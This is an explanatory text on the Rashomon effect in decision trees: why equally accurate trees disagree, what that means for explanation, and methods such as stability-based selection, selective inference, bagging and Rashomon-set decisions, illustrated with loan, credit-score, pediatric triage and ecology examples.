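Good trees can disagree because several models fit the same data well, because different outcomes would have produced a different tree, or because one variable can stand in for another. Ambiguity, discrepancy and model class reliance describe how good models differ on the same data. Cavus's experiments redrew the outcomes and refitted the tree each time, so they measure the effect of chance in the outcomes. The Rashomon importance distribution combines variation in the data with variation among models, because it resamples the cases and uses every good tree for each sample.

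When one variable can stand in for another, trees can disagree completely about importance while agreeing on nearly all cases. Suppose half the cases have feature A, and feature B matches A in 99% of cases. If a tree that splits on A has an error rate of 10%, a tree that splits on B has an error rate of about 10.8%. At a penalty of 0.01 per leaf, the second tree's penalised error is 6.7% higher, so both trees belong to the Rashomon set at a tolerance of 10%. They disagree on only 1% of cases, but reliance on A is 4.3 in the tree that splits on A and 1 in the tree that splits on B.

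Features A and B therefore each appear dispensable, although every good tree needs at least one of them. Removing A from the data hardly reveals this, because the lowest error rises only from 10% to 10.8%. Scrambling A and B together raises the error of either tree to 50%.

Conversely, trees that split on the same variable at different thresholds can disagree on many cases but agree about which variable matters.

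Scrambling correlated variables also creates combinations that never occur, such as a tall person with the weight of a small child. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) compared a boosted tree ensemble, a random forest and a neural network that each explained about 97% of the variation in held-out data. Measures that depend on unrealistic combinations ranked the three variables differently depending on the model, while a measure based on small changes within the range of the real data gave consistent results for all three models. The two tree-based models were much less accurate than the neural network outside that range. Some apparent disagreement about variables therefore comes from how models behave on impossible cases, where their predictions have no practical importance.

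More data reduces some of these sources of disagreement more than others. It reduces the effect of chance in the labels. It also helps to separate models with different true error rates, but worse models within the tolerance stay in the set unless the analyst lowers it. More data of the same kind does little to distinguish variables that stand in for each other, since it contains few cases where they differ. To choose between two such variables, an analyst needs data in which they differ more often, or outside knowledge about which one matters.

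### What good trees have in common

Good trees usually agree on a large group of cases. Even in the set of two million trees, nearly half the cases had a unanimous prediction. On the eight datasets that Marx and colleagues studied, between 47% and 96% of people got the same prediction from every good linear classifier. Cases with unanimous predictions tend to be far from any plausible threshold, in leaves where one outcome clearly dominates. Every good tree may still misclassify a case whose outcome is unusual for its features.

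Good trees also tend to agree on the few most important variables, as in the bar and coffee-house data, even though their first splits can differ. Knowing which variables do not matter may be just as informative. In the HIV study, most of the 100 candidate variables had very low importance across good trees and bootstrap samples, which narrows the choice of follow-up experiments. These can cost tens of thousands of dollars per donor.

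Agreement among good trees depends on which variables the analyst includes. For the bar data, Xin and colleagues turned 21 survey variables into yes/no features and kept the 15 that mattered most to an ensemble of boosted trees. If a rejected feature could have replaced one of the two leading features, the minimum reliance on that leading feature would be overstated.

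## Whether one tree can count as an explanation of the data

Suppose the bank fits a single tree to its loan records and presents it as the reason why some borrowers default. The evidence about unstable thresholds and rival trees supports an argument against this:

1. A tree explains the data only if its variables, their order and its thresholds reflect more than the accident of one fit.
2. Many trees of indistinguishable accuracy differ in their variables, order and thresholds.
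3. Accuracy gives no reason to prefer one of these trees.
4. So the tree that the program returned is not the explanation of the data.

One of the good trees may match how defaults really happen, but the bank cannot know that it picked that one, so it is not entitled to claim that it did. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that incompatible explanations fit all the available evidence equally well. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats it as a normal feature of reasoning from finite evidence, and notes that choosing between the explanations requires further assumptions.

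### Trees offered only as rules

The simplest reply is that a tree does not have to explain the data. If the bank uses the tree to decide, the tree describes exactly how it decides, and other good trees don't change that. The bank can also rely on the predictions without believing that the tree shows why people default. This is close to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism (1980), which holds that scientists can accept a theory because it correctly predicts what they observe, without believing its account of hidden causes.

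The reply works only if people treat the tree as just a rule, and they often don't. In the late 1970s, Breiman studied delays in criminal cases and showed a group of Colorado judges a large tree that predicted the time from arraignment to sentencing. One split separated District N, where cases took longer. Breiman didn't comment on it, but on the way out he heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." Heavier caseloads or more complicated cases could have produced the same split.

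To count as an explanation, the tree must also be the rule in use. Breiman describes a money management company that predicted stock prices with large neural networks. To explain the networks to clients, the company fitted trees to the networks' inputs and outputs and showed them the trees. Those trees at best approximated the networks and were even further from explaining the stock market.

Even a tree in daily use needs a justification, though of a different kind. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) notes that people usually deploy one clinical model without considering equally valid ones that might give the same patient a different prediction. A readable tree shows the patient which rule the hospital applied, but not why the hospital chose that rule over an equally accurate one.

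### How much the good trees really differ

Another objection is that the number of good trees exaggerates how much they differ. Many are duplicates or differ only by a small shift in a threshold. The analyst's accuracy tolerance may also admit trees that are demonstrably worse than the best one, so the argument should rest only on trees whose difference in accuracy from the best could be due to chance.

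Even with that restriction, the same data can have competing explanations. The ten loans have two, even at a tolerance of zero and with duplicates removed. Default may require both a low income and high debt payments, or either one alone may be enough if it is severe.

The same thing happens with real credit data and with models other than trees. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared several kinds of model on data from FICO, the US credit scoring company. The table shows how much each model relies on three of the 23 variables, where 1.00 means no reliance.

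| Model | Test accuracy | External risk estimate | Recent credit inquiries | Share of revolving credit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine (curved boundary between classes) | 72.7% | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

Each model's accuracy varied by 2 to 2.5 percentage points between test portions, more than the largest accuracy gap between models. Yet the most important variable in the logistic regression had no importance in the additive model.

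Disagreement of this kind can hide something the models agree on. Breiman reanalysed records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died. An earlier analysis had identified four of the 19 variables as important. The statisticians Persi Diaconis and Bradley Efron had repeated a similar selection on 500 bootstrap samples. None of the four variables appeared in more than 60% of the samples, so Diaconis and Efron concluded that nobody should take the original selection too seriously.

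In Breiman's random forest, two variables, numbers 12 and 17, were far more important than the rest. Either one alone gave an error rate of 14.3%, and using both did no better. The two were highly correlated, so a procedure that kept one tended to drop the other, and neither appeared consistently. Diaconis and Efron listed the selected variables for ten samples, and seven of those lists included one or the other. The choice between them was unstable, but the finding that one of them was useful was more reliable.

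### Breiman and Rudin on single models

Breiman's solution was to stop relying on one readable model. He gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. On a letter recognition task, a forest had an error rate of 3.4%, compared with 12.4% for a single tree, but on diabetes data the difference was small (24.2% and 25.3%).

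Breiman thought one could choose forests and still understand the data, writing that "The goal is not interpretability, but accurate information." Conclusions drawn from a fitted model are about the model's mechanism, not nature's, so a model that is easy to read can still mislead if it imitates nature poorly. On the hepatitis data, the forest had an error rate of 12.3%, against 17.4% for logistic regression and 20.6% for predicting that everyone survives. Breiman therefore trusted the forest's ranking of the variables more than logistic regression's.

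Breiman's rule was that the more accurately a model predicts, the more one can trust the variables it picks out. That rule helps when one model is clearly better, as in the hepatitis example, but not with the FICO data, where equally accurate models rely on different variables.

In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) objects that Breiman judged all decision trees by the ones CART could find. Modern programs find small trees that are much more accurate, and when outcomes are noisy, small models usually predict as well as complex ones. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair, Isaac (now FICO), raised a similar objection with Breiman in 2001, describing a readable scorecard that had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman called this an exception, but Rudin considers it the norm for such problems.

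Rudin and Breiman disagree about which model should make the predictions, but neither relies on a single tree to explain how the data came about. Breiman used forests to measure variable importance. Rudin uses the Rashomon importance distribution and argues that the same model does not have to both make the predictions and explain the data.

### Reasons other than accuracy

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that the returned tree is not the explanation because other trees are equally accurate. A criterion other than accuracy might still favor one tree. Rudin and colleagues consider the Rashomon effect more helpful than troubling. They argue that users are rarely satisfied with the first readable model they see, because they can see its flaws, and usually have to reformulate the problem and run the program again. If users have all the good models, they can instead pick one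 that meets their requirements, for example that predicted risk must never fall as the number of missed payments rises, with little or no loss of accuracy.

Simplicity does not always settle which model should count as the explanation. Rudin and colleagues found a tree with seven leaves for the FICO data whose test accuracy of about 72% matched that of the boosted trees. They also found an equally accurate additive model, which gives points for each of eleven features and adds them up. Both models are simple, but they suggest different things about how credit risk arises, because a feature's effect depends on the other features only in the tree.

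A tree's simplicity is weak evidence that the process behind the data is simple. Rudin and colleagues point out that noise favours simple models even when a complicated process produced the data. A small tree that predicts well may therefore be a lender's best choice, but it does not show that defaults have simple causes.

Subject knowledge can rule out some trees. Starting in 2007, Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from dispatchers' trouble tickets and electrical records dating back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression. The engineers could understand the logistic regression model, and their comments helped Rudin's team find problems in the data.

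A tree that an expert chose because it fits a theory is not independent evidence for that theory. A loan officer who believes that debt matters only for people on low incomes could pick one of the first three loan rules, while a colleague who thinks heavy debt is enough could pick the fourth. Both trees would classify all ten borrowers correctly. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) says that researchers have focused on finding good models and have largely left unexplored how to choose which one to show people.

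Experiments can separate explanations that fit the existing records equally well. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) looks for the cheapest intervention on which two candidate models disagree. Suppose the bank reads its four rules as causal claims. For a borrower with an income of 20 and debt payments of 35%, all four rules predict default. If the bank restructured the loans to cut the payments to 15%, three rules would predict repayment, but the fourth would still predict default because the income is below its cut-off of 23.5. A trial of debt relief for borrowers on very low incomes could therefore show which kind of rule was wrong.

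In that case, the trial would be the evidence for the causal explanation, and the trees would only have suggested what to test. When a trial is impossible, Rudin prefers to match each case with nearly identical ones that differ in the variable of interest and compare their outcomes. This avoids relying on a single fitted model, but it can still mislead if the matched cases differ in something nobody recorded. Some prediction problems have no causal answer. Rudin's example is predicting new crimes from past ones, which help with prediction but do not cause the new crimes.

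Bertsimas and Digalakis emphasise stability as a criterion. They describe a physician who uses a tree that its developers retrain as more patients' records come in. If the tree changes notably each time, the physician has good reason not to adopt it. In their view, a model that changes vastly after a slight change in the data "cannot provide trustworthy knowledge concerning the underlying problem". The reasoning is convincing because a few new records do not change the disease, so any change in the tree must come from the sample or the fitting method.

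This reasoning discredits only the parts of the tree that change. If every refitted tree splits on blood pressure but the threshold varies, the physician can still conclude that blood pressure is useful for prediction. The parts that stay the same can also be wrong. If every sample contains only borrowers whom the bank approved, every tree will have the same bias.

These criteria can justify using one particular tree, and outside evidence can support some of its splits, so a single tree may still be part of an explanation. But a good fit to the data is not enough, and the analyst has to defend each claim drawn from the tree separately. How well such claims hold up depends on what people use the tree for.

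### A triage rule used as written

Children who have had a blow to the abdomen sometimes need a CT scan to look for internal injuries. The scans carry a cancer risk, estimated at one case for every 500 abdominal scans in children under five. PECARN, a US research network for emergency care of children, used data on 12,044 children and the splitting method from CART to build a rule that identifies children who can safely avoid a scan. The rule is a tree with a single long branch that checks for seven signs one after another, and a child with none of them counts as very low risk.

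Kornblith, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and stability testing to assess clinical decision instrument performance for children*, rebuilt the rule and fitted several alternatives to the same data. Three signs recurred: marks of injury on the abdominal wall, abdominal tenderness, and a score below 14 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness and has a maximum of 15. Changing the cut-off for the coma score made little difference.

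They then tested the rule on 2,188 children from other hospitals, 62 of whom had an abdominal injury that needed treatment. The first three signs alone identified 60 of them, as many as all seven. But on the original data, the other four signs (vomiting, abdominal pain, decreased breath sounds and injury to the chest wall) identified 11 children whom the first three had missed. The seven signs are therefore not the only reasonable summary of the data, but missing an injury is much worse than doing an unnecessary scan, so doctors have a good reason to keep all seven.

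The strongest evidence for the rule comes from testing it as written. According to UC Davis Health's *New study validates prediction rules for pediatric intra-abdominal and traumatic brain injuries* (2024), researchers applied it to 7,542 children at six trauma centres before anyone knew the scan results. The rule identified all 145 children with the injuries it was designed to find, and classified 3,488 children without them as very low risk. A rule that misses 2% of injuries would have about a 5% chance of missing none out of 145, so the true miss rate is probably below 2%.

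The claim that children with none of the seven signs are very unlikely to have such an injury is therefore still sound, regardless of how PECARN found the rule or whether other rules are equally good. *Comparison of predictive tools for management of paediatric mild TBI* tested several head injury rules on the same children. CHALICE and NICE23 each identified 81.5% of the children with significant scan findings. CHALICE correctly cleared 78.3% of the others and NICE23 cleared 77.4%, so a hospital could reasonably use either.

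The claim that these seven signs in particular are the ones that matter is not justified. Using the rule also does not require a causal interpretation, since tenderness results from the injury.

Doctors also have to record the signs consistently for the rule to work as tested. Tsang, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of PECARN as a clinical decision rule for CT imaging*, applied the abdominal rule to old records from a Hong Kong hospital. It missed none of the 13 serious injuries, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 61% to 100%. It cleared 97.2% of the uninjured children, compared with 42.5% in PECARN's data. Tsang and colleagues think the 97.2% is inflated because doctors often did not write down minor signs.

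A readable tree still needs this kind of testing. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a tree that used three blood measurements appeared to predict deaths with more than 90% accuracy. Ferreira (2022), in *Time-to-event assessment for the discovery of the proper prognostic value*, notes that the tree did not perform well on data from elsewhere, possibly because of overfitting.

### A threshold read as a natural limit

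A regulator can't conclude from a split threshold that harm begins there, even if no other tree is equally accurate, because a one-split tree returns a threshold even when the outcome changes fairly steadily. People drew that conclusion about phosphorus in the Everglades, where the bladderwort's stem density changed in this way. The estimated threshold was also too imprecise to decide between the limits that Florida was considering.

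The claim that more phosphorus harms the plant has better support. Researchers added the phosphorus themselves, so the evidence for a causal effect comes from the experiment, not the tree. A regression curve fitted to the same measurements would support the same conclusion without suggesting a natural limit.

The regulator may still need to set a limit. Breiman accepted that policy decisions sometimes cannot wait for enough data, and that it is then reasonable to base them on a model built from the available data, combined with scientific common sense and knowledge of the subject. The regulator could choose the lower of the two limits and defend it as cautious, but would have to say how much loss of bladderwort is acceptable, which cannot be determined from a threshold estimate.

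### A refusal because of low income

Suppose the bank uses the original loan tree and refuses an applicant with an income of 30 and debt payments of 45%. The bank says the cause was an income below 41.5. As a claim about the bank's decision, this is true but incomplete. The applicant would have got the loan with an income of 42, but the explanation omits that cutting debt payments to 25% would also have been enough.

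Rudin and colleagues criticise lenders who use models that nobody can read and explain their decisions afterwards, because those explanations may leave out important factors or name factors that did not drive the decision. They argue that readable models avoid this problem because the model itself is the explanation. The bank's tree meets that standard if the bank reports the whole path behind a decision.

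The applicant may also take the explanation as advice for next year, which is riskier. When the bank added an eleventh borrower to its data, the new tree split on debt first and predicted default for anyone with debt payments above 43.5% of income. An applicant who raised their income to 42 but still spent 45% of it on debt would be refused again. The first explanation was accurate when the bank gave it, but adding one record changed the rule it described.

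The explanation also does not show that the data required the refusal. All four rules that fit the ten loans perfectly would refuse this applicant. But for somebody with an income of 30 and debt payments of 30%, three predict default and one predicts repayment, so a refusal would depend on which tree the bank used. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) cites a theoretical result that some multiplicity of this kind is inevitable with finite data, so more careful modelling cannot remove it entirely.

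The reason a lender gives can also depend on its choice of model. On the FICO data, a lender using boosted trees would point mainly to the external risk estimate, while one using logistic regression would point to the share of revolving credit in use, and both could be describing their own models correctly.

The claim that a low income would have caused this applicant to default has the least support. The bank's records show that borrowers with low incomes and high debt payments defaulted more often, but not what would have happened if their incomes had been higher. The bank can truthfully say that, under its current rule, it refused the applicant because of income and debt together, and that changing either one would have reversed the decision.

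## Methods for steadying, testing or choosing among trees

An analyst who must defend each of a tree's claims can make some of them easier to defend by finding a tree that changes little when the data change, or by testing a split in a way that accounts for the search that found it. They can also average many trees, or use the whole Rashomon set to reach a decision that does not depend on any one tree.

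### Picking a typical tree

Bertsimas and Digalakis look for a tree that resembles the trees grown on other versions of the data, so they first need a distance between trees. They describe each path from the top of a tree to a leaf by the class it ends in and the range of values it allows for every feature. For numerical features, the distance between two paths is the sum, over the features, of

(|difference between upper limits| + |difference between lower limits|) / (2 × full range of the feature),

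plus a fixed charge if the paths end in different classes.

In the original loan tree, one path to "repays" allows incomes from 41.5 to 75 and any level of debt. In the tree the bank got after adding an eleventh borrower, the path to "repays" allows incomes from 23.5 to 75 and debt payments up to 43.5%. Among the eleven borrowers, incomes run from 18 to 75 and debt payments from 10% to 60%. The lower income limits differ by 18, which adds 18/(2 × 57) = 0.158 to the distance between the two paths. The upper debt limits differ by 16.5, which adds 16.5/(2 × 50) = 0.165, for a total distance of 0.323.

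A program finds the distance between two trees by pairing up their paths so that the total is as small as possible. If one tree has more paths, each leftover path adds a weight that depends on how much of the features' ranges it covers. Bertsimas and Digalakis suggest a class charge of twice the maximum depth, which is 4 here. The distance between the two loan trees is then 5.14, mostly because the old tree has two leaves for "repays" and the new one has only one. Two trees of depth two can be at most 32 apart, so this is 16% of the maximum. Raising the old tree's income threshold from 41.5 to 44 would give a distance of only 0.2% of the maximum, so the measure distinguishes a small shift in a threshold from a new set of questions.

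To choose a tree, Bertsimas and Digalakis divide the training data at random into two batches, as if the second had arrived later. They grow trees of many sizes on bootstrap samples of the first batch, then do the same with all the training data. They score each tree from the full data on its average distance from the first batch's trees and on its AUC on held-out data, the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher risk than a random negative one. They discard every tree that another tree beats on one score and at least matches on the other. This left about five trees on average and never more than nine, and the analyst picks from those.

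They tested the procedure on six medical datasets. In one, about the return of sarcoma tumours, they grew trees on half of the data and then on all of it. Ordinary cross-validation gave a tree of depth four with five features on half of the data, and a tree of depth two with two features on all of it. The distance between these trees was 11.2% of the maximum. The new procedure's trees used the same features both times. One threshold moved by about 7% of its feature's range, and the distance between the trees was 0.18% of the maximum.

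Across the six studies, the steadiest tree on the shortlist was on average 38% closer to the first batch's trees than the most accurate one. Its AUC was 4.6% lower (0.76 versus 0.80), and it had 22% fewer nodes. Both trees came from the new procedure, so the 38% doesn't measure the gain over ordinary CART. It is probably also too high, because the procedure picked the steadiest tree using the same distances that then measured its success. Feature importance became only slightly steadier, with its standard deviation falling by 3.6%. The steadiest tree had a higher average AUC than the ordinary cross-validated tree in three of the six studies, so choosing for stability may reduce accuracy little compared with usual practice.

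A typical tree can still be wrong. If every greedy tree misses a pattern that appears only when two features are combined, the most typical greedy tree misses it too.

### Random splits that keep a tree steady

*Average Sensitivity of Decision Tree Learning* proposes a different way to grow a tree, designed to keep its *average sensitivity* low. This is the number of nodes that change when one case is removed, averaged over all the cases. The changed nodes are those left in both trees after removing the part they share, starting from the top. This count is stricter than the distance between paths. The original loan tree and a copy with an income threshold of 44 have different top questions, so all ten of their nodes count as changed.

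At each point in the tree, the algorithm draws a split at random and favours those with high scores. A split's score s is the number of training cases that the best tree starting with that split would classify correctly. With R candidate splits and a highest score of s*, the probability of a split is proportional to

exp(2 ln(R) × s / (a × s*)),

where the analyst sets a between 0 and 1. A larger a makes the choice more random.

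Suppose two candidates score 90 and 89, then 85 and 86 after the analyst removes a few cases. A greedy method switches from the first candidate to the second. With a = 0.1, the random method picks the first candidate with 54% probability before the change and 46% after. If the program uses the same random numbers both times, it can make the same choice in about 92% of runs.

For trees of depth D grown on n cases, the paper proves that the expected number of correct predictions is at least (1 − a)^D times the maximum. The average sensitivity is at most a constant times

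D × 2^D × ln(R) / (a × n),

so doubling the data halves the limit. The guarantee on accuracy is weak, since a = 0.3 and D = 5 ensure only 17% of the maximum. Finding the best tree below each candidate is also NP-hard, so the experiments used a faster version that scores each split as if the tree ended there.

In one experiment, a program refitted the tree 100 times, each time leaving out a random 10% of 436 breast cancer cases. With a = 0.3, the algorithm returned its original tree 72 times, compared with 10 times for a greedy method. When its tree did change, usually only a small part was different. On most of six larger datasets, steadier trees were less accurate on the training data but lost little accuracy on new data. On one dataset, the greedy trees were less stable and less accurate, perhaps because they overfitted at depth ten.

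The steadiness depends on reusing the same random numbers. A hospital that retrains its tree every year with a fixed seed would see few changes. But two hospitals that ran the algorithm on the same records with different seeds could get different trees, because several trees still fit the data about equally well.

### Why an ordinary significance test fails

A split that stays the same across refits can still be a chance pattern, because all the refits share one sample, so an analyst may want to test it. In the earlier example of eight people, those aged 22, 25, 31 and 34 answered no, and those aged 46, 49, 57 and 63 answered yes. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would divide the answers this unevenly at a cut-off of 40. There are 70 ways to distribute four "yes" answers among eight people, and in two of them all four fall on the same side of 40. The p-value is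 therefore 2/70, or 2.9%, which is below the usual limit of 5%.

That would be correct if the analyst had fixed the threshold before seeing the answers. But CART tried all seven thresholds and kept the one that divided the answers best. With different answers, it would often have kept another, and the analyst would have tested that one instead.

Searching more features raises the chance of finding a split that looks significant only by luck. Suppose ten independent features are unrelated to the outcome, and the analyst tests one split on each at the 5% level. The chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

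### Tests that allow for the search

*Selective inference* solves this by comparing the result only with datasets in which the program would have picked the same split. Neufeld, Gao and Witten's *Tree-Values* (2022) applies it to CART trees that predict a number. The method varies only the difference between the average outcomes on the two sides of a split, and works out which values would still have led CART to produce the same two groups. In one simulated example with 100 cases, CART produced the same groups if the difference was between −19.8 and −1.8 or between 0.9 and 34.9. CART would have split elsewhere if the difference was closer to zero, and an earlier split would have changed if it was beyond the outer limits.

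The selective p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one, given that CART would pick the split and the true difference is zero. Suppose the standard error is 1, and CART picks the split only if the difference is above 2 or below −2. An observed difference of 2.5 has an ordinary p-value of 1.2%. If the true difference is zero, 4.6% of samples give a difference above 2 or below −2, so the selective p-value is 1.2/4.6, or about 27%. For an observed difference of 4, the selective p-value is still only 0.14%. The correction therefore leaves strong splits significant but not those that barely won the search.

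The method also works for pruned trees and gives a confidence interval for the average outcome in a leaf. It assumes that outcomes are normally distributed around their averages with a known variance. A simpler alternative is to grow the tree on one part of the data and test it on the rest, but Neufeld and colleagues point out that a tree grown on fewer cases will be worse. Another alternative is ctree, the greedy method that was the most stable in small samples in the survival simulations. As it grows the tree, ctree tests whether each feature is associated with the outcome, but it gives no intervals for the averages in the leaves.

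*Selective Inference for CART with Binary Outcomes* (Nakamura, 2026) extends the approach to yes/no outcomes. For the eight people, CART would pick the same split in only 10 of the 70 arrangements. In two of these, all four "yes" answers are on one side. In the other eight, one person on each side answers differently from the other three, and both are far from the threshold (one aged 22 or 25, the other 57 or 63). If either were closer to it, CART would have picked a different threshold. The p-value is therefore 2/10, or 20%, instead of 2/70, or 2.9%, so a perfect split of eight people is weak evidence that age matters.

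For a split lower in the tree, the comparison covers only arrangements that would also reproduce every earlier split on the path. These soon become too many to list, so Nakamura's program samples them by swapping outcomes between cases. The test remains valid however few arrangements the program samples.

The drawback is low power. Nakamura simulated 400 cases with ten features and a true difference of 40 percentage points between two groups at the third level of the tree. When CART reached the right place, the test detected the difference 51% to 71% of the time. But CART often didn't reach it, so the whole procedure succeeded in only 11% to 21% of datasets. Smaller differences were hard to detect, and using five times as much computing hardly helped.

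Each test also applies to only one split, and a tree of depth three can have seven. If none of the seven splits reflected a real difference and the tests were independent, at least one split would still be significant at the 5% level in about 30% of such trees.

A significant result from selective inference means that the people in the group do not all have the same probability of "yes". It does not identify one feature or threshold as the right one. If two features carry nearly the same information, a tree that splits on one and a tree that splits on the other can both pass the test. Selective inference therefore protects against mistaking noise for a pattern, but it does not determine which good tree to choose.

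### Random splits with valid intervals

An analyst can choose splits at random, with known probabilities, instead of working out when a fixed rule would have picked a split. Bakshi and Panigrahi (2025), in *Classification Trees with Valid Inference via the Exponential Mechanism*, choose each split with a probability proportional to exp(ε × gain), where the gain is the drop in impurity and ε controls the randomness. (This ε is unrelated to the tolerance of a Rashomon set.) If ε is very large, the method nearly always picks the same split as CART.

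Because the program draws splits with known probabilities, the method can correct for the search. If the analyst had fixed the leaf in advance, its share of "yes" cases would follow a roughly normal curve across samples. At each possible share, the method multiplies the height of that curve by the probability that the program would have drawn the observed splits given that share. It then rescales the result and reads the confidence interval from it. The interval's guarantee holds for large samples.

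Bakshi and Panigrahi simulated 500 cases with two features, kept 100 for testing, and grew trees of depth three on the rest. They aimed for 90% of the intervals to contain the true share. Intervals that ignored the search for splits fell well short, while the corrected ones reached 90%. Setting aside 30% of the training cases to compute the intervals was also valid, but it made the intervals much longer and the trees' predictions worse. The random trees predicted slightly better than CART.

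These gains came with very random splits. By the formula in the paper, even in the least random setting, a split with three times the average gain was only about 1.2 times as likely to be chosen as an average split. Nearly random splits may do little harm in a simple problem where both features matter, but they would do more harm if most features were noise. Choosing splits at random also adds instability, since two runs on the same data can return different trees.

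An interval for a leaf might show that between 55% and 80% of the borrowers in that leaf default. Another tree can group the borrowers differently and its intervals can also be correct, so the intervals do not identify which grouping explains the defaults. Bakshi and Panigrahi leave tests of individual splits to future work.

### Averaging many trees

Bagging reduces instability by averaging the predictions of trees trained on different resamples of the data. The trees' thresholds fall in slightly different places, so the averaged prediction changes gradually where a single tree's would jump.

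In the eight-person example, any resample that contains both answers has a threshold halfway between its oldest "no" and its youngest "yes". The table gives the share of all possible resamples whose tree predicts "yes". Bagging draws eight people with replacement, and half-subsampling draws four without replacement.

| Age of new person | Single tree | Bagging | Half-subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
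| 38 | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| 40 | 0% | 26% | 34% |
| 41 | 100% | 73% | 64% |
| 42 | 100% | 90% | 80% |

Bagging shrinks the jump between ages 40 and 41 from 100 points to 47. The jump is still large because 41% of the bootstrap samples contain both the 34-year-old and the 46-year-old, and trees grown on those samples split at the original threshold of 40. Half-subsampling includes both people less often, so its curve is smoother.

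Bühlmann and Yu calculated the benefit of bagging for a simplified problem with one estimated cut-off. For a case exactly at the true cut-off, a single model predicts one of two values, L or U, with equal probability, so its variance is (U − L)²/4. The bagged prediction is spread evenly between L and U, so its variance is a third as large, (U − L)²/12. Far from the cut-off, all the resamples agree and bagging changes nothing. Bühlmann and Yu also found that half-subsampling is about as accurate as bagging and takes less computing.

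Breiman's bagging experiments showed that the gain in accuracy can be large, but it is not guaranteed. In two of the six medical studies, the most accurate single tree on Bertsimas and Digalakis's shortlist had a higher AUC than a random forest, and in a third it came close. That comparison is biased towards the single tree, because the procedure used held-out data to pick it from a large collection.

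A bagged prediction combines many trees, so no single path explains it, and the individual trees in a forest are often too large to read. In the medical studies, the shortlisted trees were on average half as deep as the largest tree in the forest, with between a half and a tenth as many nodes. An analyst can still measure which variables the forest relies on, as Breiman did with the hepatitis data, but cannot give a doctor a short list of questions.

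### Fitting a tree to a black-box model

One way to get a readable tree back is to fit it to the predictions of the forest, or of any other black-box model, as the money management company did with its neural networks. This has a statistical advantage over fitting a tree to the original data, because the analyst can keep generating cases until it is nearly certain which split is best. A bank with 1,000 loans cannot get more of them on demand, but it can generate as many artificial applicants as it likes and have the model label them.

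Suppose two candidate splits disagree on 10% of the generated cases, and one matches the model's labels 1 percentage point more often. After n cases, the better split leads by 0.01n matches on average, with a standard deviation of about √(0.1n). After about 5,400 cases, the lead reaches 2.33 standard deviations, enough for 99% certainty. If the true gap is 0.1 points, the analyst needs about 540,000 cases, which is still feasible for a fast model.

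The analyst can generate cases inside each branch, so deeper splits can have as much data as those above them. This removes one of the main reasons deeper splits are unstable. If each of a tree's seven splits is 99% certain to recur, repeating the whole procedure will give the same tree at least 93% of the time.

Some splits stay tied no matter how many samples are drawn. If the model predicts "yes" only for cases that have both A and B, and the two features are equally common and independent, splitting first on A is exactly as good as splitting first on B. Sampling to break the tie would go on forever, so the analyst needs a sample limit and a tie-breaking rule. Thresholds also settle slowly when the model's predictions change smoothly, with an error that shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size. It therefore makes sense to allow only round numbers as thresholds.

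The result also depends on which artificial cases the analyst generates. The best threshold shifts with the range of cases, as it did when a study recruited older people. Generating cases from the wrong range would therefore give a very precise threshold for the wrong population. If the analyst draws each feature independently, the tree may use many of its splits to imitate the model on combinations of feature values that never occur.

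Extra sampling makes the tree a stable summary of one fitted model, but that model still comes from the same limited data. On the FICO data, boosted trees and logistic regression were about equally accurate but relied on different variables. Trees fitted to these two models could each be perfectly reproducible and still give different accounts of credit risk. A small tree also only approximates the model, so it may not show the real reason for an individual decision.

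### Choosing from the whole Rashomon set

When a program lists every good tree, the analyst can choose among them for reasons other than accuracy. Suppose the bank knows every applicant's income but pays $20 to verify debt payments. All four loan rules classify the ten borrowers perfectly, and the bank can check income first in each. The two rules with an income threshold of 41.5 need a debt check for six of the ten borrowers, or $12 per applicant on average. The rule with a threshold of 48.5 costs $14, and the rule "income at most 23.5 or debt above 43.5%" costs $16. The bank has a good reason to use one of the cheapest rules, but that reason is unrelated to why borrowers default.

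A lender can choose by fairness in the same way, for example by picking the good tree with the smallest gap in refusal rates between two groups. This search creates the same problem as the search for splits. If each group has 100 people and about half are refused, chance alone moves the measured gap by about 7 percentage points. With thousands of trees to choose from, the chosen tree's measured gap will tend to be smaller than its true gap, so the lender should check the gap on new applicants. Choosing by outside knowledge avoids this problem if the analyst states the requirement before looking at the trees.

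An analyst can also keep all the trees and report how far they agree. The bank could tell a loan officer whether all four of its rules predict default for an applicant or only some of them do. Whether the trees all agree is more informative than the exact share on each side, because duplicate trees distort that share. Similarly, the range of a variable's importance across the trees shows how far they agree about that variable. Reporting ranges takes little extra work once the trees have been listed, but the lender still has to decide what to do when the trees conflict. Refusing to predict for unstable cases can remove most of the people the model is meant to find.

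### Decisions that hold for every good tree

Sometimes one decision is acceptable whichever of the similarly accurate trees is right. Bonasera and Pisinger (2026) search for such decisions in *Largest Rashomon sets of decision trees for robust contextual optimization*. In their example, a restaurant must order ingredients before it knows the day's demand. A tree predicts demand by putting the day in a leaf with similar past days, but another tree of nearly the same accuracy may put it in a leaf with different ones.

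Suppose each missing portion costs 3 and each leftover portion costs 1. The best tree groups tomorrow with three days when demand was 20, 30 and 40. The cheapest order for those days is 40, with an average cost of 10. A second good tree groups tomorrow with days of 30, 40 and 50, where an order of 40 costs 13.3 on average. If the manager wants an average cost of at most 13, an order of 40 misses that target under the second tree. Any order from 41 to 43 meets it under both trees. An order of 41 raises the average cost under the best tree only from 10 to 11.

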